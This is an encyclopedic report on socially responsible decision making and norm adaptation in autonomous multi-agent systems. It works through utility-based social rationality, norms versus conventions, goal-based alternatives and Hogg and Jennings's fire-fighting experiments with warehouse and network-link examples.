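# Socially responsible decision making and norm adaptation in autonomous agents

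## Agents, private goals and shared rules

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, such as a trading program or a warehouse robot that picks its own route to a shelf. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in a shared environment whose actions affect one another. Socially responsible decision making and norm adaptation are two ideas from the late 1990s about how an agent in such a system should take account of the others. In socially responsible decision making, the agent keeps its autonomy but considers how its actions affect others and the whole system. In norm adaptation, the agent changes the rules of conduct it holds or follows, in response to experience, advice or the behaviour of others.

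Socially responsible decision making and norm adaptation both address the conflicts that can arise between an agent's goals, which are usually its owner's, and the interests and rules of the group in which it acts.

### Utility and the social dilemma

Designers often express an agent's goals as a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for that agent. A delivery robot's utility might fall with every minute of delay. Since most actions have uncertain results, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. In *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, Hogg and Jennings (2001) describe this self-interested maximisation as the dominant idea of rationality in agent design up to that time.

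Agents that maximise their own utility can produce poor outcomes even when every agent calculates correctly. For example, two programs, A and B, share a network link. Each can limit its traffic (restrain) or send as much as it likes (grab). The table below shows invented utilities, with A's first and B's second in each cell.

| | B restrains | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
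| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by restraining. If B grabs, A gets 1 by grabbing and nothing by restraining. Grabbing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Two maximisers end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This pattern is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest case of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. Hogg and Jennings see it as illustrating a limit of game theory as a guide to building agents, because the theory can produce poor results for everyone without some binding force that secures cooperation.

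One possible solution is to change what the agents maximise. A social welfare function combines the utilities of several agents into one ranking of outcomes, and the simplest such function adds them up. The totals in the table are 6 when both agents restrain, 5 when one grabs and 2 when both grab. An agent that maximises the total will restrain whether B restrains (6 against 5) or grabs (5 against 2). If B grabs, the agent gets nothing while B gets 5, so maximising the total leaves the agent open to exploitation.

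Another remedy is to change the consequences of grabbing and leave the agents' utilities as they are. Suppose that other users of the link impose a penalty *p* on anyone who grabs. If B restrains, A then gets 5 − *p* for grabbing and 3 for restraint; if B grabs, A gets 1 − *p* for grabbing and 0 for restraint. Restraint is better in both cases once *p* is larger than 2. A sanction is a penalty or reward that someone gives for breaking or keeping a rule. This calculation leaves out who bears the burden of punishing, and it assumes that a penalty only reduces the payoff. That assumption is doubtful, at least for people. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that introducing a fine may increase violations by destroying the moral incentive to comply.

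Rules can also work without penalties, by limiting an agent's options. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* describes researchers' growing interest in norms as restrictions on the behaviour that a utility function would otherwise produce. Such an agent might rule out "grab" before it compares the utilities of its other actions.

### Telling norms from their neighbours

In this report, a norm is a group's rule about what its members must, may or must not do, upheld by expectation and sanction. This is close to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), which adds that a rule can influence behaviour without being written down. Andrighetto and colleagues adopt a template from the philosophers Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela, in which an individual of kind F in group G ought to perform task T in situation C. For example, a customer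 (F) among the people in a bakery (G) ought to join the end of the line (T) when others are already waiting (C). The situation matters, since nobody expects an emergency ward to treat patients in order of arrival.

Several other things look like norms to an outside observer. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what would happen if one person acted differently, and why everyone else carries on as before.

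Someone who jumps the bakery queue saves a few minutes at the expense of the others, who glare or object, but if everybody did it, everybody would be worse off. Queueing is thus a norm that keeps a small social dilemma under control. The sociologist Christine Horne sorted norms by whether they are good or bad for the individual and for society. In *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008) single out norms that are bad for the individual but good for society, and give the example of a norm against littering. Such norms are hard to establish because a selfish agent would like to enjoy a clean park and leave the effort to others.

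Driving on the left in Britain is a convention, a shared way of acting that each person follows because the others do. A driver who moves to the right on her own gains nothing and risks a head-on collision, but she would switch if everyone else did. Self-interest sustains a convention, whereas in a dilemma it undermines the rule. Andrighetto and colleagues accordingly describe conventions as simpler rules with little or no sanction attached. They also point out that the British practice came before the statute, so the same conduct can rest on both convention and law.

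A tax rule is a law, which an authority makes, publishes in writing and enforces through courts. A newcomer can learn how to queue by watching other people, but can't learn the rate of income tax that way. Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela similarly distinguish norms that an authorised body creates from norms that rest on a group's mutual beliefs. But some well-established norms become laws, as Savarimuthu and colleagues note.

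Andrighetto and colleagues treat values as private standards by which a person judges how much different things matter. Someone who is vegetarian because she thinks it wrong to kill animals for food, for example, is acting on a personal value. She keeps to the diet even when she eats alone or with people who would not mind if she ate meat. The same diet becomes a norm in a religious community whose members expect it of one another and reproach those who lapse, so what a person eats does not show whether her diet reflects a personal value or a norm.

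When it rains, people all along a street put up umbrellas, though no rule tells them to. Each person wants to stay dry and would use an umbrella even on an empty street, and nobody reproaches someone who gets wet. Umbrella use is therefore only a regularity of behaviour, like eating and sleeping, which Andrighetto and colleagues give as examples of things everyone does without a convention.

These distinctions matter for a machine that has to learn norms by observation. A program that only counted actions might record that nearly everyone queues and nearly everyone carries an umbrella, and would have no basis for distinguishing the two. The two differ in how people react to exceptions, which are rare in a group that follows its norms closely.

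Researchers define norms differently. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) describes one approach in which norms can be regularities of behaviour that arise without enforcement. By the definitions used here, some of those are conventions. Norm emergence, the formation of a shared norm or convention from many local interactions without a central author, therefore covers problems of very different difficulty. Learning self-restraint in the situation shown in the table above is much harder for agents than settling on one side of the road, a convention that suits each of them.

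A norm must also be something an agent can break. Andrighetto and colleagues compare a train that passengers can board without a ticket, at the risk of an inspection and a fine, with a metro station whose gates open only for ticket holders. The inspection is a soft constraint, and the gate is a hard one, or nearly so, since people do climb over it. If a designer makes a breach completely impossible, the agent has no decision to make, and in their view the concept of a norm no longer makes sense.

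### Two ways to build the agent

How an agent could take in a norm depends on how it makes decisions, and two designs matter most here. In the belief-desire-intention model, the agent has beliefs about the world, desires for states it would like to bring about, and intentions, which are the smaller set of aims it has committed to. It forms plans for those aims and reconsiders them when its beliefs change. Nothing in this model is inherently social, as Andrighetto and colleagues note, so designers who want the agent to heed obligations have to add them.

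In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with little or no knowledge of which actions are good. It tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards those that bring the most reward over time. If others penalise the agent for breaking a norm, it can learn to follow the norm from its rewards, without an explicit statement of the rule.

### Servants of the whole, or agents for themselves

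In the 1990s, designers of multi-agent systems had two established approaches, which *On being responsible* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999) compares. In the top-down approach, a design team splits a problem into smaller ones and assigns these to agents. The designers give the agents their goals and make them benevolent, so that they act for the needs of the overall system. In the bottom-up approach, each agent pursues its own goals and decides for itself whether to cooperate, and any organisation arises from these separate efforts.

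The top-down approach avoids the social dilemma by removing the private goals that cause it. That may be acceptable when one firm owns every robot in a warehouse. Hogg and Jennings object that it subordinates the agent's autonomy to the system and so loses much of the benefit of the agent-based approach. The top-down approach also requires a designer with authority over all the agents, and there is none when different owners send their programs into the same market.

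The bottom-up approach keeps agents autonomous but brings back the dilemma. Self-interested agents get in each other's way, duplicate work and use common resources badly, which can hurt an agent as well as its neighbours. *Socially Rational Agents*, a 1997 conference paper by Hogg and Jennings, called the usual decision function "solipsistic" because it took no account of anyone but the agent.

Two proposals tried to find a position between these approaches, and one was a decision rule. *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents* (Jennings and Campos, 1997) described agents that keep their local autonomy but draw resources from the wider community and supply resources to it. *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents* (Kalenka and Jennings) developed a principle for how such agents choose actions. The agent still compares outcomes, but it also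 counts the benefit to others.

The other proposal, by Boman and Verhagen in 1998, identified social intelligence with norm adaptation, emphasising the rules an agent lives by and how they change. According to Savarimuthu and colleagues, one mechanism they used was normative advice, in which a group's leader tells agents what to do and the agents come to internalise the norm, following it without needing an external sanction. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) later gave the general motive, which is that norms are a key element of human social intelligence and so may be essential for artificial agents that work with people. Their caution is warranted because artificial systems don't always need the mechanisms that natural ones use. Aircraft, for example, fly without flapping their wings.

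The proposals can disagree about a single case. An agent that weighs benefits might jump a queue whenever it would gain more than those waiting would lose in total. An agent that has adopted the queueing norm would keep its place, even if the norm no longer benefited anyone.

### Who writes the rules

Research on norms among artificial agents grew into its own field, and in March 2007 participants in a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany agreed on a definition of its subject, the normative multi-agent system. Boella and colleagues report that such a system is organised by "mechanisms to represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify, and enforce norms", along with mechanisms for deliberating about norms and detecting when agents break or fulfil them. A narrower definition from 2005 required explicitly represented norms, agents that could decide whether to follow them, and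 a normative system that specified how far the agents could modify them.

The longer list of verbs reflects a change of outlook. Boella and colleagues contrast a legalistic view, in which norms regulate agents from above and agents often comply for fear of sanctions, with an interactionist view, in which norms grow out of interactions among the agents. In the interactionist view, agents may comply because their goals happen to coincide, because they share values or because they feel part of the group, and blame or exclusion by their peers is often a sufficient sanction.

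The same authors arranged systems on a scale of five levels. At the first level, a designer imposes the norms and the system enforces them automatically. At the second, agents can refer to explicit norms when they communicate and negotiate, and at the third, they can add or remove norms under fixed procedures. The fourth level is a social reality that the agents largely organise for themselves, and the fifth, which the authors left to the future, is a new moral reality. In 2008 they placed all existing systems on the lowest three levels, and they expected each step up to require far more effort than the one before.

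The lower levels are attractive because people can read the rules before the agents start. But Savarimuthu and colleagues argue that an open virtual world allows so many states and actions that central monitoring takes too many resources, so norms have to come from the agents' own interactions. Designers can also misjudge what participants will do. Sony designed the Sleeper, a monster in its online game EverQuest, to be unkillable. As Boella and colleagues retell it, close to 200 players joined forces and had nearly killed the monster when Sony intervened to save it. After an outcry, Sony let them win the next day. This doesn't show that software agents could make better rules, since the players were people and their one-night alliance was not a norm.

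As the payoff table shows, an agent that learns only from its own rewards on the shared link tends to learn to grab if no one penalises it. An agent that copies a population of grabbers will do the same. Agents need something to steer their learning towards restraint, such as a penalty, a teacher or a concern for others in their utility. The dispute over learned and designed norms is largely about how much of this steering a designer must supply in advance and how much the agents can work out among themselves.

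## What makes an agent's decision socially responsible

Jennings and Campos modelled their rule for socially responsible agents on a principle that the computer scientist Allen Newell had stated for single agents.

### From the knowledge level to the social level

An engineer can describe a chess computer as circuits that switch voltages, or as a program that manipulates symbols. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed a level immediately above the program, which describes the computer as something that knows the rules of chess and wants to win. A later commentary with the same title stresses that these levels are different descriptions of the same whole system, each with its own laws of behaviour.

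Newell's law for the knowledge level is the principle of rationality, which holds that an agent will select an action it knows will lead to one of its goals. Suppose a warehouse robot has the goal of emptying a lorry by noon and knows that fetching a forklift will achieve this. An observer can predict, without reading the robot's code, that it will fetch the forklift. *Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies* quotes Newell on this advantage, that an observer who ascribes knowledge and goals to an agent needs no model of its processing.

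Newell's principle covers one agent and its own goals, which may include helping others but don't have to. Jennings and Campos therefore placed a "social level" directly above the knowledge level, for matters that arise only among several agents, such as cooperation and competition. David and colleagues explain that this level was meant to let people analyse the behaviour of a whole society of agents without studying how each one works inside. The new level needed its own law of behaviour, which Jennings and Campos called the principle of social rationality.

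### The principle of social rationality

Under this principle, a member of a responsible society may select "an action whose joint benefit is greater than its joint loss". The joint benefit combines the agent's gain with that of the overall system.

In this invented example, agents A, B and C are each unloading a lorry at a warehouse, and B has fallen behind and asks A for help. One unit of utility is worth one minute. If A helps, A loses 3 units because its own lorry has to wait, C loses 1 because A and B block the aisle, and B gains 5. The joint benefit of 5 exceeds the joint loss of 4, so A may help.

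The comparison uses only the size of the gains and losses, not who bears them, so A's loss of 3 would count the same if A had been helping others all day. It also needs a common scale. If B's lorry holds frozen fish and A's holds bricks, a minute's delay matters more to B, and the utilities have to reflect that. Hogg and Jennings state in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making* that they assume the agents' utilities are comparable.

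It is less clear whose gains and losses to count. If "the overall system" includes A, A's loss is counted twice. The system gains 1 (5 − 3 − 1), A loses 3, and the combined result is −2, so A would not be permitted to help. If "the system" means everyone except A, the others gain 4, A loses 3, and the result is +1. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, summarise a later version of the principle as the benefits minus the losses of the agent and its society, which is still ambiguous. Hogg and Jennings later used a formula that removes the ambiguity by adding the agent's own utility to that of all the other agents, so that each agent is counted once. The calculations below also count each agent once.

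The result also depends on which agents count as part of the society. If C belongs to another firm and A ignores it, the joint loss falls to 3. If B is the outsider, A sees only losses.

Sometimes an agent can't identify who will benefit from its decision. Mohamed and Huhns discuss a mattress lying in a road, which slows every driver until someone stops to move it. By default in their simulator, driving around the mattress takes 5 clock cycles and removing it takes 10. Stopping therefore delays a driver by 5 extra cycles and saves 5 for each driver who comes later. Under the principle of social rationality, a driver may stop if at least two more cars are on the way, since one car would only balance the loss, but the driver has to guess how many are coming.

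### Why "may" and not "must"

Newell wrote that the agent *will* select the action, whereas Jennings and Campos wrote that it *may*. If an agent had to perform every action that passes the test, it would soon face contradictory requirements. For example, agent A might be able to help B, with a net benefit of 1, or a fourth agent, with a net benefit of 4, but not have time for both.

Giving an agent permission to help, rather than a duty, also protects its autonomy. Several researchers of the period, including Cristiano Castelfranchi, took benevolence to mean doing whatever others asked, and so held that benevolent agents were not autonomous. Mohamed and Huhns answer that benevolence can be voluntary. In their account, a driver decides to move the mattress without being asked, and society does not punish a driver who passes it by. They add that a driver whose passenger is having a heart attack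 will not stop.

The principle permits an action whose benefits exceed its losses but doesn't require it, so an observer who knows every utility in the warehouse still can't predict whether A will help. The social level therefore loses some of the predictive power that made the knowledge level attractive. Taken literally, the principle doesn't even forbid actions whose losses exceed their benefits, because it only gives a condition under which an action is allowed. Jennings and Campos presumably meant to rule such actions out. Hogg and Jennings later chose a stricter rule, under which the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of utilities.

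### Social attitudes at the warehouse

The principle describes one of many attitudes an agent could take. In *On Social Attitudes*, Kalenka and Jennings (1995) aimed to identify the range of attitudes that occur when agents solve problems together, and to explain how and why some come to prevail. They also examined the commitments to oneself and to others that follow from each attitude. They argued that different attitudes lead to overall systems with radically different properties.

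In their 1999 chapter, Kalenka and Jennings turned from attitudes to the functions agents use to make decisions. They offered a framework for comparing these functions and proposed a socially responsible decision principle, which they tested in a multi-agent system for unloading lorries at a warehouse. They claim that the principle enables both the individual agent and the system to perform well. Jennings and Campos had reported both benefits from their own experiments.

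Hogg and Jennings say that the attitudes in the framework include helpfulness and cooperativity. Mohamed and Huhns report that Kalenka and Jennings defined a benevolent decision function as one that accepts every request. The table below compares that function with three others in the invented warehouse case and two variations on it. A selfish agent counts only its own utility, and a selfless agent counts only that of others.

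| Effect of A's help | Selfish A | Selfless A | A that accepts every request | A under social rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A −3, B +5, C −1 (total +1) | refuses | helps | helps | may help |
| A −3, B +5, C −3 (total −1) | refuses | helps | helps | has no permission |
| A −3, B +1, C −2 (total −4) | refuses | refuses | helps | has no permission |

Selflessness and social rationality both allow A to help when C loses only 1, but only selflessness allows it when C loses 3. A selfless agent ignores its own loss, so it helps because the others gain 2 overall, even though the three agents together are worse off. If every agent in a group behaved this way, they could waste a lot of effort on favours that do the group more harm than good. An agent that accepts every request does even worse, since it helps even when its help harms the others on balance.

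A responsible agent would also refrain from making some requests for help. If B would gain 3 from a request but A and C would lose 4 in total, a selfish B would still ask. The principle of social rationality would not permit B to ask, provided that A would grant the request.

Although A loses 3 by helping in the original case, the principle can benefit each individual if the agents take turns. Suppose each of the three is equally often the one who needs help, the one who can give it and the one who waits in the aisle. If all of them help whenever they may, each gains 5, loses 3 and loses 1 over three occasions, for a net gain of 1. If all are selfish, each gets nothing. But a single responsible agent among selfish ones loses 3, because it gives help and receives none. The condition that the agent be "a member of a responsible society" is therefore important. One safeguard is to be selective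 about whom to help. Mohamed and Huhns describe experiments by Sandip Sen in which agents helped only those who had helped them or might do so later, and did better in the long run than purely selfish agents.

B could also secure A's help by paying it. If B gives A 4 of the 5 units it gains, A and B each end up with +1, so even a selfish A agrees. C still loses 1 and isn't compensated. In a 1997 panel discussion, published as *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), Castelfranchi distinguished such external incentives from social motives that an agent learns or has from the start. The economist Ken Binmore was sceptical of relying on motives. He argued that a workable society can't depend on people being saints and has to accept that they respond to incentives. He was talking about people, but the same problem arises when agents belong to competing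 owners, who would each profit from making their own agent a little more selfish.

Experimental support for the principle was still narrow at this stage, and both favourable results came from researchers testing rules they had proposed themselves. Hogg and Jennings point out that Kalenka and Jennings left out limits on an agent's time and computing power, and that their framework had no mechanism for an agent that belonged to several groups at once. *Distinguishing social agent behaviour* (Kalenka and Jennings, 2002) partly filled the second gap with a formal framework in which an agent can reason about benefits to itself, to particular subgroups or to the whole system.

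### Four objections

David and colleagues accepted the social level but thought that Jennings and Campos had given it the wrong law. In their view, any law above the knowledge level has to be about goals, as Newell's principle is, and calculating utility belongs at a lower level, among the details of how an agent works.

They first complain that utility replaces the agent's real motives. The warehouse agent's goal is an empty lorry, and a system that fails to complete its goals performs badly even if its total utility is high. Castelfranchi had said on the panel that utility is a device for choosing among an agent's motives, not a motive itself. That also answers the complaint, because if utility only ranks outcomes, a designer can assign a high utility to an empty lorry and the agent still has its goal.

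The number does lose information, however. A loss of 3 for A could mean that A will miss a deadline or merely stand idle, and a colleague looking for a way to make up the loss would need to know which. Hogg and Jennings similarly concede that a single, all-inclusive utility function hides how and why an agent reasons. The objection therefore shows that utility is a poor explanation of what agents do, but not that comparing utilities is a bad way to decide. The comparison also doesn't have to be a detail of processing, because "five is more than four" is a test of the action and leaves open how A arrived at the figures.

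A more practical worry, raised by David and colleagues, is that maximising utility takes a lot of computing power, and that an agent without enough of it loses some of the autonomy the principle was meant to preserve. Newell's principle, by contrast, is compatible with an agent of any capacity. Hogg and Jennings largely accept that computation is a problem. They consider it feasible to examine the utility functions of tens of agents, but prohibitive in most cases to examine hundreds or thousands, and they acknowledge that no agent can really know the utility functions of all the others. In their 2001 paper, agents estimate those functions from past dealings and can leave some acquaintances out of the sum. Leaving out an acquaintance can lead an agent to help when helping lowers the total. If A leaves out C in the case where C loses 3, A compares a benefit of 5 with the remaining loss of 3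 and helps.

Even so, the original principle requires less computation than David and colleagues suppose. Jennings and Campos asked agents only to check whether an action's benefits exceed its losses. Among 100 agents, that takes 100 estimates, whereas finding the best of 20 actions takes 2,000. David and colleagues also admit that reasoning about whose goals to adopt is computationally complex. Their warning holds for large systems, but it gives little reason to prefer goals to utilities.

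Their third complaint is that an agent built on the principle can't set aside a social norm for a competing goal, because it can't change its underlying aim of maximising utility. They doubt, for example, that a utility principle could represent a multinational company's choice to buy a newspaper at a loss purely for prestige. This example is weak, because a designer can give prestige a utility like anything else. It is also hard to see how an agent could break a principle that only grants permission, since an agent that declines to help has not disobeyed.

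The objection is stronger if the warehouse has a norm against leaving a half-empty lorry unattended. Helping B would break this norm, but the joint benefit still exceeds the joint loss, so A may go. The norm has no influence on A unless the designer has counted the breach itself as a loss. David and colleagues would instead represent the norm as a goal that the agent can weigh against its others, an idea close to later designs in which agents can refuse a norm. The objection succeeds on this point, because the principle of social rationality lets an agent value the effects of an action but gives it no way to recognise a norm.

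Finally, David and colleagues say that joint utility can't explain why agents form organisations. In the theory they favour, agents work together because each depends on others for things it can't do alone, and a sum of utilities doesn't record who depends on whom. They add that if one agent takes on another's goal, the two may calculate utility differently and settle on different actions. The 2002 framework lets an agent count the benefit to a subgroup but doesn't explain why the agent joined it, so it doesn't answer the criticism about forming organisations. Jennings himself later called for a richer conception of social life among agents. *The organisation of sociality*, which he wrote with Panzarasa, draws on organisation theory to supply one. The criticism correctly identifies a limit on what the principle covers, but this would be a defect only if a rule for choosing actions also had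 to explain how groups arise, which Newell's principle doesn't do either.

### Five principles based on goals

David and colleagues propose five principles instead of a single comparison of utilities. Each principle permits an agent to select an action or adopt a goal.

| | If the agent knows that... | ...then it may |
|---|---|---|
| **P1** | one of its actions will lead to one of its own goals | select that action |
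| **P2** | one of its goals makes it dependent on another agent | adopt a goal of that agent |
| **P3** | another agent believes that one of its actions will lead to one of its own goals | select that action |
| **P4** | one of its actions will lead to a known goal of another agent | adopt that goal |
| **P5** | another agent wants it to perform an action | perform that action |

At the warehouse, A empties its own lorry under P1. If A will need B's trolley later, P2 allows A to take on B's goal in exchange for using it. Under P3, if B is convinced that A would finish sooner by starting with the heavy crates, A may follow that advice even if it can't tell whether B is right. Under P4, A may help simply because it knows its help will get B's lorry empty. P5 allows A to do as B wishes without asking why.

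Designers can combine the principles to give agents different characters. An agent with P1, P2 and P3 is rational but not benevolent, since it helps others only for its own ends. Adding P4 to P1 gives a benevolent agent, the kind that takes on tasks others announce. David and colleagues call an agent with P5 alone "a pure slave". A responsible agent follows as many of the five principles as its resources allow, and only P1 to P3 when it has nothing to spare.

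These principles are easier to apply when an agent can see what others want but can't measure how much they want it. But they don't handle the warehouse case well, because C. David and colleagues assume that agents don't interfere harmfully with one another and leave such conflicts to further principles they don't supply. P4 lets A adopt B's goal whether B gains 5 or almost nothing, and whether C loses 1 or 3. The comparison of joint benefit and joint loss was designed to account for these differences.

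The complaint about hard-wired norms also applies in part to the proposed replacement. David and colleagues describe their principles as "hardwired" laws for generating goals, although a designer can choose which ones an agent follows and change the selection while the system runs. They leave the choice among permitted goals and actions to a lower level of the agent, which may maximise utility. The two proposals are therefore closer than one would think from the criticism. An agent could use goals to identify ways to help others, then compare utilities to decide whether the help was worth what it would give up.

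### Responsibility for harm an agent has not noticed

In all these proposals, an agent is responsible because of the way it decides. Conte and Paolucci (2004), in *Responsibility for Societies of Agents*, treat responsibility as a fact about the agent that an outside observer can establish. An agent is responsible for a state of the world that it has the power to prevent. It is socially responsible if that state is also a social harm, which they define as a loss that reduces other agents' power to achieve their goals, whether or not those agents know about it.

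An agent can be responsible for harm it didn't cause, intend or foresee. Bystanders who watch a burglary and do nothing share responsibility for the victim's injuries because they could have intervened. Parents are responsible for damage their small child causes, even when the child is not.

Suppose a fallen pallet in the warehouse aisle is delaying C, and A is close enough to move it but has not looked in that direction. The principle of social rationality does not apply, because A has not considered moving the pallet. In Conte and Paolucci's view, A is still responsible for the delay if it could have looked. A robot with no means of detecting the pallet would not be responsible, because Conte and Paolucci count the ability to foresee consequences among the powers that make an agent responsible.

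Conte and Paolucci separate responsibility from guilt, which requires that the agent also caused the harm. Responsibility still makes the agent accountable, so it has to give reasons for what happened, repair the damage or perhaps accept a punishment, though extenuating circumstances can reduce its responsibility. An agent can turn down a particular task or role and the responsibilities that come with it, but it can't give up the basic responsibility that comes from having the power to prevent harm.

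The two views can differ on A's choice in the original case. Under the principle of social rationality, A may either help or refuse. If A refuses and B's delay counts as a social harm, A is responsible for it because it could have prevented it. If A helps, it causes C to lose a minute. On these definitions, A is answerable for some harm whatever it does. This may be less demanding than it seems, because an accountable agent first owes a reason, and the comparison of 5 with 4 is a good one. Mistaken estimates are harder to excuse. If A expected C to lose one minute and C lost three, A followed the decision rule properly on its own estimates but still has to answer for the result.

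A designer may want an agent to act on its responsibilities before any harm occurs. *Towards Forward Responsibility in BDI Agents* describes a way to do this in the belief-desire-intention model. Each agent ranks its responsibilities by priority and uses the ranking when selecting its intentions. Agents that share a responsibility can change its priority when too few or too many of them are attending to it. If A, B and C shared responsibility for keeping the warehouse aisle clear, A could give it higher priority after learning that B and C were busy, and go to look for fallen pallets.

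## How much weight to give to others

The principle of social rationality permits an agent to help others but doesn't determine whether it will. Hogg and Jennings propose a stricter rule that does. For each action, the agent multiplies its own utility by one weight and the others' total utility by another, then adds the two products. It picks the action with the highest sum. The weights set how much the agent values others' utility relative to its own, so a designer can change them and measure the effect.

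### From a group's welfare to one agent's choice

The weighted sum comes from economics. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) describes social welfare as a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. These utilities have to be cardinal, which means the size of the difference between two of them matters, not just which is larger.

Hogg and Jennings list three conditions that go with this function. Every individual chooses rationally under risk, by comparing expected utilities. The group's ranking of outcomes follows the same rules. If every individual is indifferent between two outcomes, those outcomes rank equally for the group.

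The weighted sum follows in a few steps. Because of the condition about indifference, the group's welfare *W* can depend only on the individuals' utilities. Now take a lottery that yields outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* otherwise. Each individual's utility for the lottery is the average of that individual's utilities for *x* and *y*, weighted by their probabilities, and the group's welfare has to average in the same way. Only a linear function turns averages of utilities into averages of welfare. With suitable zero points, the welfare of an action *a* is therefore

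*W*(*a*) = α₁*u*₁(*a*) + α₂*u*₂(*a*) + … + αₙ*u*ₙ(*a*),

where *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the utility of the action for individual *i* and αᵢ is that individual's weight. Nothing in the three conditions makes the weights equal, or even positive. Harsanyi held that whether they have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much factual information about the individuals is available.

Hogg and Jennings put this function inside each agent. In the simplest version, the agent has one weight for itself and one for everybody else. For agent A in the warehouse, the rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

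*W*(*a*) = α_self × *u*_A(*a*) + α_soc × [*u*_B(*a*) + *u*_C(*a*)].

If A helps B unload, A loses 3, B gains 5 and C loses 1, so the others gain 4 between them. If A refuses, nothing changes. Suppose A gives the others' total a social weight of *w* and its own loss a weight of 1 − *w*. A then helps when −3(1 − *w*) + 4*w* is greater than zero, which is when *w* is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. In general, an agent that would lose *c* to give the others a net benefit of *b* helps when *w* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *b*).

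The table shows the results for this case, and for the variation in which C loses 3, under the five pairs of weights that Hogg and Jennings used in their experiments. A positive number means A helps.

| Attitude | Own weight : social weight | C loses 1 | C loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | −1.25 | −1.75 |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
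| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | +2.25 | +0.75 |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | +4 | +2 |

With equal weights, A ranks actions the same way as it would by the unweighted total. When the weight on others is below one half, A passes up some chances to make the group better off. When it is above one half, A makes some sacrifices in which it loses more than the others gain, as the last column shows.

The rule also changes the dilemma on the shared network link, where two programs get 3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both grab, and 5 and 0 if only one grabs. If B holds back, A's weighted result is 3 for holding back and 5(1 − *w*) for grabbing, so A holds back when *w* is above 2/5. If B grabs, A's weighted result is 5*w* for holding back and 1 for grabbing, so A holds back when *w* is above 1/5. If both agents have weights above 2/5, both hold back and the dilemma disappears. If both weights are between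 1/5 and 2/5, each agent gets a higher weighted result by grabbing when the other holds back and by holding back when the other grabs, so the dilemma becomes a contest over who gives way.

Psychologists study the same quantity in people and call it social value orientation. They often express it as an angle θ, with a weight of cos θ on a person's own outcome and sin θ on the other person's. At 0° people care only about their own outcome, at 45° they care about both equally, and at a negative angle they want the other person to do badly. In the first warehouse case, A would help at angles above about 37°, where tan θ exceeds 3/4. A designer can give a reinforcement-learning agent this kind of orientation by adding a share of the other agents' rewards to its own.

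### Whether the utilities can be added

The threshold of 3/7 assumes that one unit of utility means the same for A, B and C. The agents' choices can't establish this, because multiplying all of B's utilities by ten keeps its options in the same order and so doesn't change what it chooses. But it raises the combined gain to B and C from 4 to 49, so A helps at any weight above 3/52, or about 0.06. If B's utilities are divided by ten instead, B and C have a combined loss of 0.5 and A never helps.

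Without a common scale, the weights have no definite meaning. A could still look for actions that make someone better off and nobody worse off. Helping B fails this test because A and C lose, but refusing leaves B worse off, so A can't use the test to choose between the two actions.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people, though he acknowledges that many modern economists reject such comparisons. His common unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, an idea from the economist Edgeworth. With an added assumption about majority preferences, he derives an unweighted sum of utilities, which corresponds to a social weight of one half here. However, his unit is hard to apply to a warehouse robot.

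*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses another doubt, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection". Harsanyi's theorem is about numbers that represent choices, and unless these numbers are connected to well-being, it is unclear why anyone should want a larger total. This is less of a problem for artificial agents if the numbers stand for something their owners care about, such as minutes or fuel. But competing owners have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and an agent that trusts the reported figures will help whoever exaggerates most.

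### Fighting fires with five attitudes

Hogg and Jennings avoided these difficulties in their experiments by measuring every agent's utility in the same way, by the land it lost to fire. They used Phoenix, a simulated park in which agents called firebosses fight fires with bulldozers. They had used a fire-fighting scenario in 1997 to illustrate an early version of their rule.

Six firebosses each look after one region and can lend one another bulldozers. When a fire breaks out, a fireboss can fight it with its own machines or ask a neighbour for another. An extra bulldozer saves land but leaves the lender less prepared for a fire of its own. The fire also grows while they exchange messages and the bulldozer travels, and the neighbour may refuse. The fireboss estimates how likely the neighbour is to have a fire and how likely it is to agree, and revises the second estimate as requests succeed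 or fail. It then chooses the option with the highest weighted sum.

Hogg and Jennings gave each agent one, two or three bulldozers, three being the most it would need for a single fire. They also varied how fast the agents made decisions, which produced similar results. Each run had between two and six randomly generated fires, and they averaged the results over 12 runs.

When all six agents had the same attitude, balanced agents lost the least land across the park. This was predictable, because equal weights make an agent maximise the total, which was also the measure of success. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether agents with rough estimates and little time could get this benefit in practice.

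Selfish agents did badly, especially when bulldozers were scarce. They wasted time asking for bulldozers from equally selfish agents, which never lent any. Agents with a selfish tendency did somewhat better because they asked only when an extra bulldozer would make a noticeable difference. Selfless agents lost less land than both, but more than balanced agents. They gave no weight to their own burning land, so they rarely asked for help even when a neighbour had a spare bulldozer. When each agent had three bulldozers, the differences between attitudes shrank because agents needed less help.

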